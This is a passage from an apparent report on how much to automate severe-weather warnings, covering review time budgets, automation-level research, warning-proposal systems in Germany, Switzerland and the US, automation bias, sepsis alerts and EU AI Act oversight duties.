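For the tornado, the right level of automation depends on how many storms need attention at once. Suppose a forecaster takes three minutes to prepare a warning without help, which is within the four-minute limit for one storm. If two storms become dangerous together, the second warning is ready after six minutes, and people in that storm's path have three minutes to act instead of five. If the software drafts each warning and the forecaster needs only one minute to check it, the forecaster can issue warnings for four storms within the limit.

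Updating existing warnings also takes time. If each warning needs a three-minute update every 15 minutes, a forecaster with four warnings spends 12 of every 15 minutes on updates and has three left to look for new storms. Cutting each update to one minute would leave 11 minutes.

Average times are misleading in these calculations. A forecaster may approve most drafts in a minute but take six over an ambiguous storm, which is where the office most wants a person's judgement. The time budget has to allow for these slow reviews and for the places the hazard will reach first.

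### Six questions for each function

Time is one of six factors to consider. The office should consider all six for each function, because they may apply quite differently to detecting a storm than to deciding whether to warn about it.

| Question | Reason for more automation | Reason for less |
|---|---|---|
| How long can a person take? | Review would use time that people need to act | Hours remain for review |
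| How many threats are there at once? | More than the staff can follow | One or two |
| How reliable is the software at this task? | It matches the staff on the same cases, including the busiest days | Nobody has tested it, or it tends to fail in the most dangerous cases |
| What does each kind of error cost? | Errors do little harm, or a suitable threshold avoids the worse kind | Misses and false alarms are both expensive, and the balance depends on local circumstances |
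| Can the office withdraw the result? | A correction arrives before people do anything costly | People act immediately and can't undo it |
| Who answers for it? | A named person sets the limits, reads the records and can switch the software off | Nobody has both the authority and the information |

Reliability should be measured separately for each task. Forecasters' complaints about the storm plumes showed that software can estimate a storm's severity well and still predict the wrong direction. In that case, it makes sense to keep the software's probability and have the forecaster set the storm's motion. An office with only a single score for the whole system wouldn't consider dividing the work this way.

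Whether a warning can be withdrawn also depends partly on how soon people have to act on it. If an office issues a flood warning 11 hours ahead and cancels it an hour later, most families will have done little more than pack. If it cancels a tornado warning after ten minutes, schools will already have emptied their classrooms, and an earthquake alert is over before anyone can correct it.

Organisations can easily put off deciding who is responsible for a warning until something goes wrong. When a forecaster approves warnings, it is unfair to hold them responsible for one they had no time to check. If the software issues warnings alone, responsibility moves to the people who chose the threshold, accepted the test results and keep the system running. Shneiderman recommends detailed audit trails, similar to aircraft flight recorders, so that organisations can study failures and near misses.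 A useful record of a warning would include the data the software received, its output, what the forecaster saw and changed, and the time of each step.

The answers can conflict. For example, the software may produce many false alarms when there is no time for review. The office can then automate responses that do little harm if the alert is wrong, such as slowing trains, but not more harmful ones, such as shutting down a factory.

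Applied to the three hazards, the six questions suggest these starting points.

| Function | Earthquake | Tornado | River flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic | Automatic, plus spotters' reports | Automatic, plus calls to people near the river |
| Analysing information | Automatic | Software flags and ranks storms; the forecaster checks them | Software runs several models; forecasters compare and adjust them |
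| Deciding | Automatic, using thresholds that people set beforehand | The forecaster decides, with or without a machine's proposal | Forecasters decide, consulting local officials |
| Acting | Automatic | Software assembles and sends the text once the forecaster has decided | The same, but staff also telephone those in most danger |

The bottom two rows differ most for tornadoes, where software can do nearly all the writing while a person makes the whole decision. The National Weather Service's use of AI to translate warnings takes this division further. A forecaster decides that a warning is necessary and sets its area and expiry time before the software translates it, so the translation doesn't affect whether people get a warning.

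There are good reasons to automate translation. Translating a tornado warning by hand into several languages would take too long, and few offices have staff who speak all the languages their public does. But while an awkward phrase does no harm, a mistranslation that tells people to leave a building when they should shelter inside it could kill them.

The forecaster's review of the English warning can't catch such a mistake, and approval by someone who doesn't read Vietnamese gives no human control over the Vietnamese text. A translator can do most of the checking in advance, because warnings consist largely of standard sentences that need to be approved only once. In the parts that a forecaster writes for a particular storm, simple software can confirm that the numbers, times and place names match the English. A bilingual reader needs to check the rest, either before the warning goes out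 or soon enough afterwards to correct it.

### When the software stops working

The out-of-the-loop problem may connect the software's reliability and the forecaster's ability, which the six questions treat separately. It creates a trade-off in which more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

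The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, which they summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" in the title). A system had a higher degree if it did more of a given function, or if it also took on later functions such as deciding and acting.

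Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each experiment, it ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1, if every increase in automation lowered the result, to +1, if every increase raised it.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
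|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the fourth fell just short of significance. The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automating the analysis of information with automating the choice of what to do. In those experiments, the average was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance by hand afterwards. This is probably because choosing an action forces people to keep track of the situation, which helps them when they have to take over.

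For a warning office, the important distinction is between software that gives a storm a 60% chance of producing a tornado and software that recommends a warning. The two may use the same model and differ only in a threshold, but the second makes part of the forecaster's decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* similarly recommends that pilots keep the final decision to release a weapon, because they performed better that way in its combat simulation.

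The figure of −0.90 deserves caution because it appears, from the individual results, to rest on only two of the six experiments. Tau also uses ranks rather than effect sizes, so a delay of one second and a delay of one minute can produce the same value. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and no experiment trained participants to handle automation failures. A forecaster with 20 years' experience might recover from a failure much better, or might have more skill to lose.

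The results give no support to the popular advice that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase seemed to carry some extra risk, so no level offered the benefits for free. Whether an increase is worthwhile depends on how often the software fails. Suppose that a higher level prevents one unit of harm whenever the software works and adds 40 units whenever it fails. If *p* is the probability of failure, the higher level is better when

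(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 40, or *p* < 1/41, which is about 2.4%.

Software that fails on 1% of storms over a year passes this test easily. But if it fails on 5% of storms during major outbreaks, the same level of automation does more harm than good on those days, and an office that knows only the yearly average wouldn't see this.

### A test in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Eight licensed crews tested pressure relief valves in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, using software that guided them through the procedure. Each crew worked without automation and at three higher degrees of it. In every scenario, one valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice the leak and close it off with another valve. The same fault then complicated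 a later emergency.

Crews dealt with the fault about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not show the predicted change. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

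- The valve failed, but the software guiding the crew didn't. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness test asked crews how important various plant measurements were. People can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and the study gave this little weight.
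- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare gains in normal operation with losses in failure.

The first objection is weaker than it looks. The stuck valve halted the procedure, so the software could not continue and the crew had to find a solution. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a later paper from the Jamieson and Skraaning side of the dispute, uses three aviation safety events to argue that too narrow a definition of failure leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. Warning software can go wrong in the same way. If a radar sends bad data, a tracking program may run as intended and still put a storm in the wrong county.

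The objection about awareness is stronger, because the crews rated the measurements after each scenario ended, when they might have worked out what they had missed. The defence for waiting is that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disturbs the work. That is true, but a rating of importance still doesn't test what someone knew at a given moment during the scenario.

As for the number of crews, the two researchers later added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated a 94% chance (the statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and again found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance. A large effect in that control room is therefore unlikely, but one is still possible with other software. One is also possible among staff who meet a type of failure for the first time, because every crew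 in the study faced a stuck valve repeatedly.

Both sets of findings may be right. An experienced crew with good software may handle a fault in the plant well, while people in general struggle when the software itself fails without warning. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for real workplaces. Until an office that automates its decisions has tested its own staff, it should assume that automation could make them worse at recovering from failures.

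### Where the expert's judgement belongs

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about how to divide the work. Many experts want to analyse the situation themselves and use automation as a check, which is how Karstens and colleagues say forecasters traditionally used radar algorithms. The great advantage of this approach is that the expert forms an opinion before seeing the automated result, so a disagreement between the two is informative.

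How informative it is depends on what happens next. Suppose the invented office from earlier, which warned for 80% of 50 tornadic storms and 10% of 950 harmless ones, adds software that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the office's. The figures are averages, so some include half a storm.

| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecaster | 40 | 10 | 95 | 0.28 |
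| Warn if either would | 48 | 2 | 180.5 | 0.21 |
| Warn only if both would | 32 | 18 | 9.5 | 0.54 |

If either the forecaster or the software can trigger a warning, almost no tornadoes are missed, but false alarms nearly double. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. The check is mainly useful for showing the forecaster which storms to look at again. The two would disagree on 187 storms, 16 of them tornadic, so the check works only if the forecaster has time for a second look and can identify those 16. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because forecasters and software rely on the same radar and will often make the same mistake.

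Others would automate the routine cases so that experts can concentrate on the hard ones. The storm testbed supports this, because forecasters who had to keep redrawing every outline had less time for the radar data. Balfe et al.'s *Impact of Automation* offers some further support from outside the testbed. People doing a complex control task reported less workload as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. add that a middle level might bring much of the benefit at a lower cost.

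The difficulty is deciding which cases are routine. If the software sorts them, its worst mistake will be to label a dangerous storm routine, because no expert will then look at that storm. If the forecaster sorts them, every storm still needs some of the forecaster's attention.

What experts do with the time they save also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed but still requires attention to the road, and highly automated driving, which lets the driver look away. With either one, drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. Similarly, a forecaster who uses the saved time to study the most dangerous storm will probably be more aware of the situation than one who uses it to answer the telephone.

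Shneiderman replaces the ten-level list with two separate axes, automation and human control, so a design can be high on both. Surgical robots, for example, let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. WarnGen is a modest example, because the forecaster can still change the track, the area and the hazard.

He makes exceptions for tasks that require rapid action, such as inflating an airbag, where the computer needs full control and the designers must test it extensively beforehand and monitor it in use. He also warns against too much computer control and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that could push the nose down, but the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. Because too much human control can also be deadly, some railways have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast.

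Shneiderman's two axes improve on the ten-level list, but forecasters still have limited time. A forecaster may be able to edit any of 40 storms on the screen but have time to edit only four, which leaves very little control over the 40 together. Shneiderman also argues mainly about what designers should aim for, and examples of good designs can't show how often a warning office would achieve one.

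Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues make the more basic criticism that a single scale of levels misdescribes work that people and machines do together. Shneiderman quotes them as saying that designers "have succumbed to myths of autonomy" that lead to further misconceptions. A level specifies who makes a decision, but not how the forecaster learns that the software has lost track of a storm, how the software gets a spotter's report, or what the neighbouring office sees. Two systems at the same level could differ in all these ways, and one could be much safer than the other.

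Shneiderman lists others who have doubted the scale. A 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board found that levels of autonomy had been unproductive for planning development. Sheridan, who helped create the ten-level list, was surprised by how seriously people took it. But the critics don't agree on what should replace it. Some researchers describe computers as teammates, which Shneiderman thinks is a mistake because it obscures the responsibility of the people in charge.

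Jamieson and Skraaning question whether designers can use such scales to predict performance. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from laboratory data, so researchers should derive principles from studying real work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. For a warning office, rating each function is a good way to make sure that nobody automates a decision by accident, even if the rating can't predict how well the forecasters will perform.

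### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

These positions lead to different predictions, so an experiment could test them. Forecasters would work through the same recorded storms under different arrangements, on quiet and busy shifts, with some faults added to the software.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts should analyse first | They catch more of the software's errors than colleagues who see its answer first | They catch no more, or their warnings come too late on busy shifts |
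| Machines should handle routine cases | Experts detect more of the difficult storms on busy shifts | Dangerous storms get lost among the "routine" ones |
| High automation and high control are compatible | With good controls, experts work faster and still correct faults as well as they do manually | Corrections get worse as automation rises, however good the controls |
| A single scale misdescribes joint work | Results differ widely between systems at the same level, depending on how they share information | The level predicts the results, and information sharing adds little |

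The first two positions might each prove better on a different kind of shift. An office could use that result to work out how many storms a forecaster can analyse independently before the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of extra accuracy.

To avoid the weaknesses of the nuclear study, such an experiment should measure routine performance as well as recovery, and ask forecasters during the event what each storm is doing and where it will go next. The faults should include a complete shutdown, a storm that disappears from the display, and a believable but wrong direction of motion, because forecasters may take much longer to notice a misplaced storm than a blank screen.

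Finding enough participants is the hardest problem. A fault surprises each forecaster only once, because they then start looking for the next one. If 80% of forecasters caught the first fault under one arrangement and 50% under another, researchers would need roughly 40 forecasters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. The 2014 storm experiment had six forecasters in total. Several offices could get enough participants by running the same recorded storms and faults during their regular training and pooling the results.

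## Letting the expert approve, edit or reject a proposed warning

A warning proposal is a first guess complete enough to go out as a warning once a person approves it. Proposals appeal to weather services because software can do the slow work of drawing warning areas and setting times while a forecaster still decides whether to warn. Germany, Switzerland and the United States have each developed such systems, which differ in how often proposals arrive and what the forecaster does with them.

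### AutoWARN in Germany

The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), was already trying out proposals at its national warning centre in 2009. Reichert (2009), in *AutoWARN*, describes the original idea: the software constantly updates its proposals, and a forecaster monitors them and changes them where necessary. The system entered regular service in 2015. Reichert, Hess and colleagues (2017), in *The Operational Warning Decision Support System AutoWARN*, set out how it works:

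1. A program named ModelMIX combines several weather models into one forecast. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that converts the models' output into the probability of, for example, gusts above the warning threshold.
2. A second program, NowCastMIX, covers storms that already exist. Every five minutes it combines radar-based storm tracking, observations and model output, using fuzzy logic, which can treat a condition such as "heavy rain" as partly true.
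3. AutoWARN turns both results, which have a resolution of one kilometre, into proposed warnings.
4. The forecaster opens the proposals in an editor on the ordinary forecasting workstation, then checks and changes them or draws separate warnings by hand.
5. The outcome is a final "warn status", from which software produces every text and map, including app displays for about 11,000 municipalities.

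The forecaster can change a warning's area, level, attributes or type, according to *Improving automated weather warning proposals in AutoWARN using new products* (Hirsch, Schröder and colleagues, 2017). All the products come from one status, so a single correction or mistake there affects all of them, and there is no later step where someone would see the mistake.

Constantly updated proposals create work for forecasters even when little has changed. Schröder, Reichert and Heizenreder argued in *The automated generation of weather warning proposals* (2015) that forecasters should see only the proposals that differ significantly from warnings already in force. Reichert and Schröder reported in *Improving Decision Support Systems for the Operational Weather and Warning Services* (2018) that the software by then took account of both the current warnings and its own previous proposal when making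 a new one. Using both is sensible because, if the software used only its last proposal, a storm could drift out of its warning area through steps that were each too small to count as a significant change.

The proposed warnings are better for some hazards than others. Schröder and colleagues found that the proposals would let DWD warn of gusts and continuous rain earlier, with similar accuracy. Two years later, Hirsch and colleagues still rated only the gust proposals as good enough for operational use. Heavy rain varies so much over short distances that rain gauges miss a lot of it, and snow measurements are sparse and full of errors.

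Thunderstorm warnings remain largely manual. *Closing the gap between nowcasting and warning* (Hammelmann, Brune and colleagues, 2026) reports that DWD forecasters detect storms and then draw warning regions around them, and that on busy days the workload can make those regions inconsistent. DWD is now automating this step, but updates every five minutes can make the warning level jump up and down before a storm arrives. A prototype therefore smooths the level over several updates and rounds the start and end times. This would also give a reviewer fewer changes to check, though heavy smoothing could delay the response to a storm that is intensifying. The work is part of a new warning system that DWD is introducing, which Feige (2026) describes in *From concept to reality*.

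### Rain proposals in Switzerland

MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, has given its forecasters proposals for rain warnings since the end of 2025. The proposals arrive once each morning, and forecasters remain responsible for issuing the warnings, according to Beusch, Knirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from operationalizing a rain warning proposal algorithm for forecasters at MeteoSwiss*.

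Beusch and Mahlstein (2025), in *Generating automatic warning proposals for forecasters at MeteoSwiss*, explain how the algorithm turns a noisy forecast into a few large areas. The algorithm first gives each grid point a warning level based on the rain forecast to accumulate there. It then groups the times with substantial rain into events and, for each event, keeps only the largest accumulation at each point, with its level and time. Finally, it merges nearby areas with the same level, deletes small ones and fits the rest to Switzerland's 159 official warning regions.

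The algorithm sets the timing last. A proposed warning ends when the accumulation peaks and starts one accumulation period earlier. For example, if the 24-hour total peaks at 6 pm on Tuesday, the warning runs from 6 pm on Monday to 6 pm on Tuesday. If the end times within a large area vary widely, the algorithm splits the area in two.

Forecasters supplied the rules about size and timing, so they have some control over every proposal before they see it. But in applying these rules, the algorithm deletes small features, which may include a small area of very heavy rain. A forecaster who looks only at the finished proposal cannot tell that the rain was there. To check the proposal properly, the forecaster has to go back to the forecast behind it, and there is time to do so because proposals arrive only once each morning.

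In *How severe weather warnings are prepared*, MeteoSwiss reports an average hit rate of 86% for its severe-weather warnings (target 85%) and a false alarm share of 20% (target 30%). Those figures cover all hazards, so we can infer little from them about the rain proposals. For thunderstorms, by contrast, an algorithm has sent the alerts itself since the summer of 2026, according to Swissinfo's *MétéoSwiss adopts AI for thunderstorm warnings*.

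### The PHI recommender in the United States

Calhoun and colleagues describe a prototype that would turn their automated storm plumes into proposed warnings. It runs in Hazard Services, newer warning software that the National Weather Service has been phasing in since 2019. The prototype starts the warning area at the storm's centre and extends it to the plume's outer edges, using the plume's speed and direction, for a set duration such as 45 minutes.

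By default, a proposal would appear when a storm's probability reached a threshold between 40% and 60%. Each office could set its own threshold, and individual forecasters could adjust it with a slider. Severe thunderstorm warnings would come first and tornado warnings later. Calhoun and colleagues want the proposals to provide a baseline for lower-priority storms, leaving forecasters more time for complicated ones, and to make warnings more consistent between forecasters. The slider works against consistency, because two forecasters in the same office with thresholds of 40% and 70% would see different proposals for the same storms.

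Storms in North Dakota in June 2025 give an idea of how the recommender might behave. For two of them, the office issued its first severe thunderstorm warning when the probability was 65% and 62%. A recommender set to propose warnings at 50% would have proposed both slightly before the forecasters issued them. For another storm, the plume pointed southeast, but the forecaster's warning assumed the storm would move east, which fitted its movement better at the time. Less than half an hour later, the storm turned southeast, as the plume had indicated. The forecaster was right to disagree with the software at first, but anyone who overrides a proposal has to keep checking whether the override is still correct.

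As of October 2026, no public evidence shows that any office uses the recommender to issue real warnings. Calhoun and colleagues expected version 4 of Hazard Services, then on trial at 14 offices, to reach the whole country between April and June 2026, but they described the recommender only as a possible addition. The National Severe Storms Laboratory, which develops PHI, still calls it an experimental product with limited availability.

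Hazard Services is part of AWIPS, the workstation system forecasters have used since the 1990s. The National Weather Service plans to retire AWIPS by early 2028 and replace it with a cloud-based system named HIVE, according to Weatherboy's *National Weather Service Meteorologists Move to the Cloud* (2026). HIVE must support everything forecasters now use operationally, but that requirement doesn't guarantee support for a recommender that is still a prototype.

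Any test of the recommender should compare it with Hazard Services alone, which is already faster than the older software. During a tornado outbreak in March 2025, the St. Louis office issued 50 warnings in four days. US Harbors' *New Hazardous Weather Warning System Proves its Mettle* quotes a senior meteorologist there as saying that Hazard Services let forecasters issue warnings faster and handle several at once.

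### What happens if nobody responds

| | AutoWARN | MeteoSwiss rain proposals | PHI recommender (prototype) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data update | Every five minutes for existing storms | Proposals arrive once each morning | Every two minutes |
| Who decides | The forecaster, by approval | The forecaster, by approval | The forecaster, by approval |
| If nobody acts | No new warning | No new warning | No new warning |
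| What the forecaster controls | Area, level, attributes and type of warning | Whether to issue the warning; size and timing rules agreed in advance | Whether to issue the warning; the probability threshold |
| What the proposal shows | A warning area, beside the forecast data | Regions with a level, a start and an end | A warning area on top of the probability plume |

All three systems use approval, not veto. The choice between the two matters most on days when forecasters can't get through the whole list.

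Suppose twelve proposals appear and a forecaster reviews eight before the storms arrive. If 40% of the other four are correct, approval loses 1.6 correct warnings on average, while veto issues 2.4 false alarms. With M and F again as the costs of a miss and a false alarm, veto does less harm when

1.6 × M > 2.4 × F, or M/F > 1.5.

If only 20% of the unreviewed proposals are correct, veto is the better choice only when a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Veto therefore suits cases where the proposals are accurate and missing the hazard would do great harm.

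Forecasters also need enough time to use a veto. If each warning goes out after 60 seconds and a check takes 45, a forecaster who receives three proposals together can finish checking only one before they all go out. If the software breaks down when approval is required, forecasters can still issue warnings by hand, but under a veto system a fault could send dozens of false warnings before anyone noticed. An office can avoid some of these problems by passing a proposal to a second forecaster once it has waited two minutes.

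### How many proposals one person can review

The share of a forecaster's time that reviewing takes is

number of storms × time per review ÷ time between reviews.

If a forecaster reviews twelve storms every ten minutes and spends 45 seconds on each, the reviews take 540 of the 600 seconds, or 90% of the forecaster's time. Delegating half the storms reduces this to 45%.

Proposals don't arrive evenly, so this difference in load makes a larger difference in waiting time. In a standard queueing model, where proposals arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average wait before a review begins is the review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). With a 45-second review time, the average wait is 45 × 9 = 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, at 90% load and about 37 seconds at 45% load. The invented tornado example earlier allowed four minutes for human review, so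 at 90% load the average wait would exceed that limit before anyone opened the proposal.

Edits add to the forecaster's workload. If four of the twelve proposals need changes that take two minutes each, a round of reviews takes 14 minutes instead of nine, and the forecaster can't finish before the next round begins. Frequent updates add even more work. Reviewing all twelve storms every five minutes would take 180% of one person's time, which explains why DWD wanted its forecasters to see only significant changes.

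The office also has to decide who handles the other half of the storms. A colleague can review them with the same care. If software issues the warnings instead, the load falls by the same amount, but nobody checks the warnings. Weak storms far from towns are the obvious ones to leave to software, as long as any that strengthen or change direction go back to a person.

### When approval becomes a formality

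Approval becomes a formality when forecasters approve a proposal whether or not it is right. Lack of time is the most common reason, but screen design matters too. If approving takes one click and rejecting means redrawing the whole area, a busy forecaster has a reason to approve doubtful proposals.

The approval rate is a poor way to detect this. Suppose ten out of 100 proposals are bad. A careful forecaster who rejects eight of the bad ones, and four good ones by mistake, approves 88%. A forecaster who rejects twelve at random also approves 88%, but stops only about one of the bad ones. A forecaster who approves everything is still right 90% of the time.

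An office needs to know how many bad proposals its forecasters catch. It can measure this by mixing proposals with known faults into a training session, where no real warning is at stake. It can also compare review times, because forecasters who spend the same few seconds on an ambiguous storm as on an obvious one are probably not checking either proposal.

### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Even people with enough time may approve a bad proposal because of automation bias. Its two forms, following wrong advice and missing a threat that the system didn't flag, can need different remedies.

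*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flying task. Half had help from a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer missed 41% of the problems it failed to mention, compared with 3% for those working without it. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, even though they knew their gauges were completely reliable.

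Wrong suggestions can mislead experienced professionals too, though less often than inexperienced ones. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

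In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how people read scans when software fails to mark a cancer. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of scans with software that marked suspicious areas, and 19 others examined the same scans without it. The readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark properly. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases, so the experiment shows that missing marks can mislead people, but not how often they do so in a clinic.

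In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported experiments in which teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss problems that the computer hadn't mentioned. Working in pairs reduced neither error. A second signature may therefore not be a reliable safeguard, because two people who both trust the software may make the same mistake.

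Holding people accountable produced better results, at least with students. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. But in an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998), professional pilots did no better when told they were accountable. Pilots who already felt personally responsible checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but an office may not be able to create that feeling with an instruction.

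None of the three weather systems, as their developers describe them, has forecasters record their own judgement before they see the proposed warning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) included this step in an experiment with 199 people. This step and other designs that made people think before accepting an answer reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked these designs less.

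Committing first also has a drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. For storms, an office could limit the step to a quick "warn" or "don't warn" in cases near the warning threshold, where an independent opinion is most valuable.

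This wouldn't help with storms that get no proposal. During Hurricane Beryl, the probabilities of severe weather were so low that a recommender with a 40% threshold would have proposed almost nothing all day. A forecaster reassured by the near-empty list would have missed most of the severe weather. The most direct protection is for forecasters to regularly check the whole radar picture with the proposals hidden, and the office has to include time for this when it calculates the review load.

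### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used proposed warnings in far more cases than any weather office has. One use is to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so software scans patients' records and alerts staff.

One widely used sepsis prediction model comes from Epic, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied it to the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The results below are for a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

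| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. They had recognised many of these cases themselves. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts. The last figure is the most useful kind for an office considering a recommender, because it measures what the alerts add to what the experts already know.

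TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. In five hospitals it flagged 82% of sepsis cases, according to *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* by Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022). Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. They dismissed most of the alerts they evaluated, so approval wasn't a formality. But the 38% isn't comparable with Epic's 12%, because a clinician's confirmation is an opinion that the alert may have influenced.

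In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

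The adjustment matters because nobody randomly assigned patients to fast or slow confirmation, so prompt confirmation could appear to save lives even if speed made no difference. For example, half the patients might have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while the other half have a confusing illness and a 20% risk, regardless of speed. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, 13.3% of the promptly confirmed patients die, compared with 17.5% of the others.

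Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, among other things, but records may not show how confusing a case looked to the doctor. The bias could run the other way if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study can't show how patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS. A trial that introduced the system in different wards at randomly chosen times could test this. One of the senior researchers founded the company that sells the technology, which is another reason for an independent trial.

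The Epic model also seems to have relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, so a doctor could not treat its alert as a fully independent second opinion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without. It did so 62% of the time when the study counted all predictions up to the point where patients met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, when the study excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

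### Independent evidence in 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

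Petrov gave several reasons in interviews, including one with David Hoffman for the Washington Post (1999). He had learned to expect that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radar showed nothing.

A formula for updating odds helps to show how much each reason was worth:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of it if there isn't).

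Suppose the odds of an attack that night were 1 to 10,000, and an alarm was 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. The alarm would raise the odds to 1 to 100. If radar would detect nine in ten real attacks and almost always show nothing when there was no attack, an empty screen would then lower the odds to about 1 to 1,000.

But radar can't see missiles until they rise above the horizon, so in the first minutes its screen would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way, and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 100. The four additional launches also added little evidence, because they came from the same satellite system, and whatever had caused the first false detection could easily cause more. Petrov's best independent evidence was his knowledge of how a nuclear war was likely to begin, and that could have been wrong. His decision is well known partly because it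 turned out to be right, so it doesn't prove that officers' instincts are generally more reliable than satellites.

Forecasters face the same problem when they check a tornado proposal against the radar data that produced it. During the North Dakota storms, stray energy from outside the main radar beam contaminated some of the tornado probabilities. A forecaster who glanced at the same scan could have seen the same false rotation. A second radar is better evidence because it views the storm from another angle. For the first tornadic storm that night, the probability was 50% from one radar and, two minutes later, 40% from another. A spotter's call is better still because it doesn't depend on radar. If the approval screen showed which sources a proposal had used, the forecaster could check it against different ones.

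### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) requires the companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
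- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

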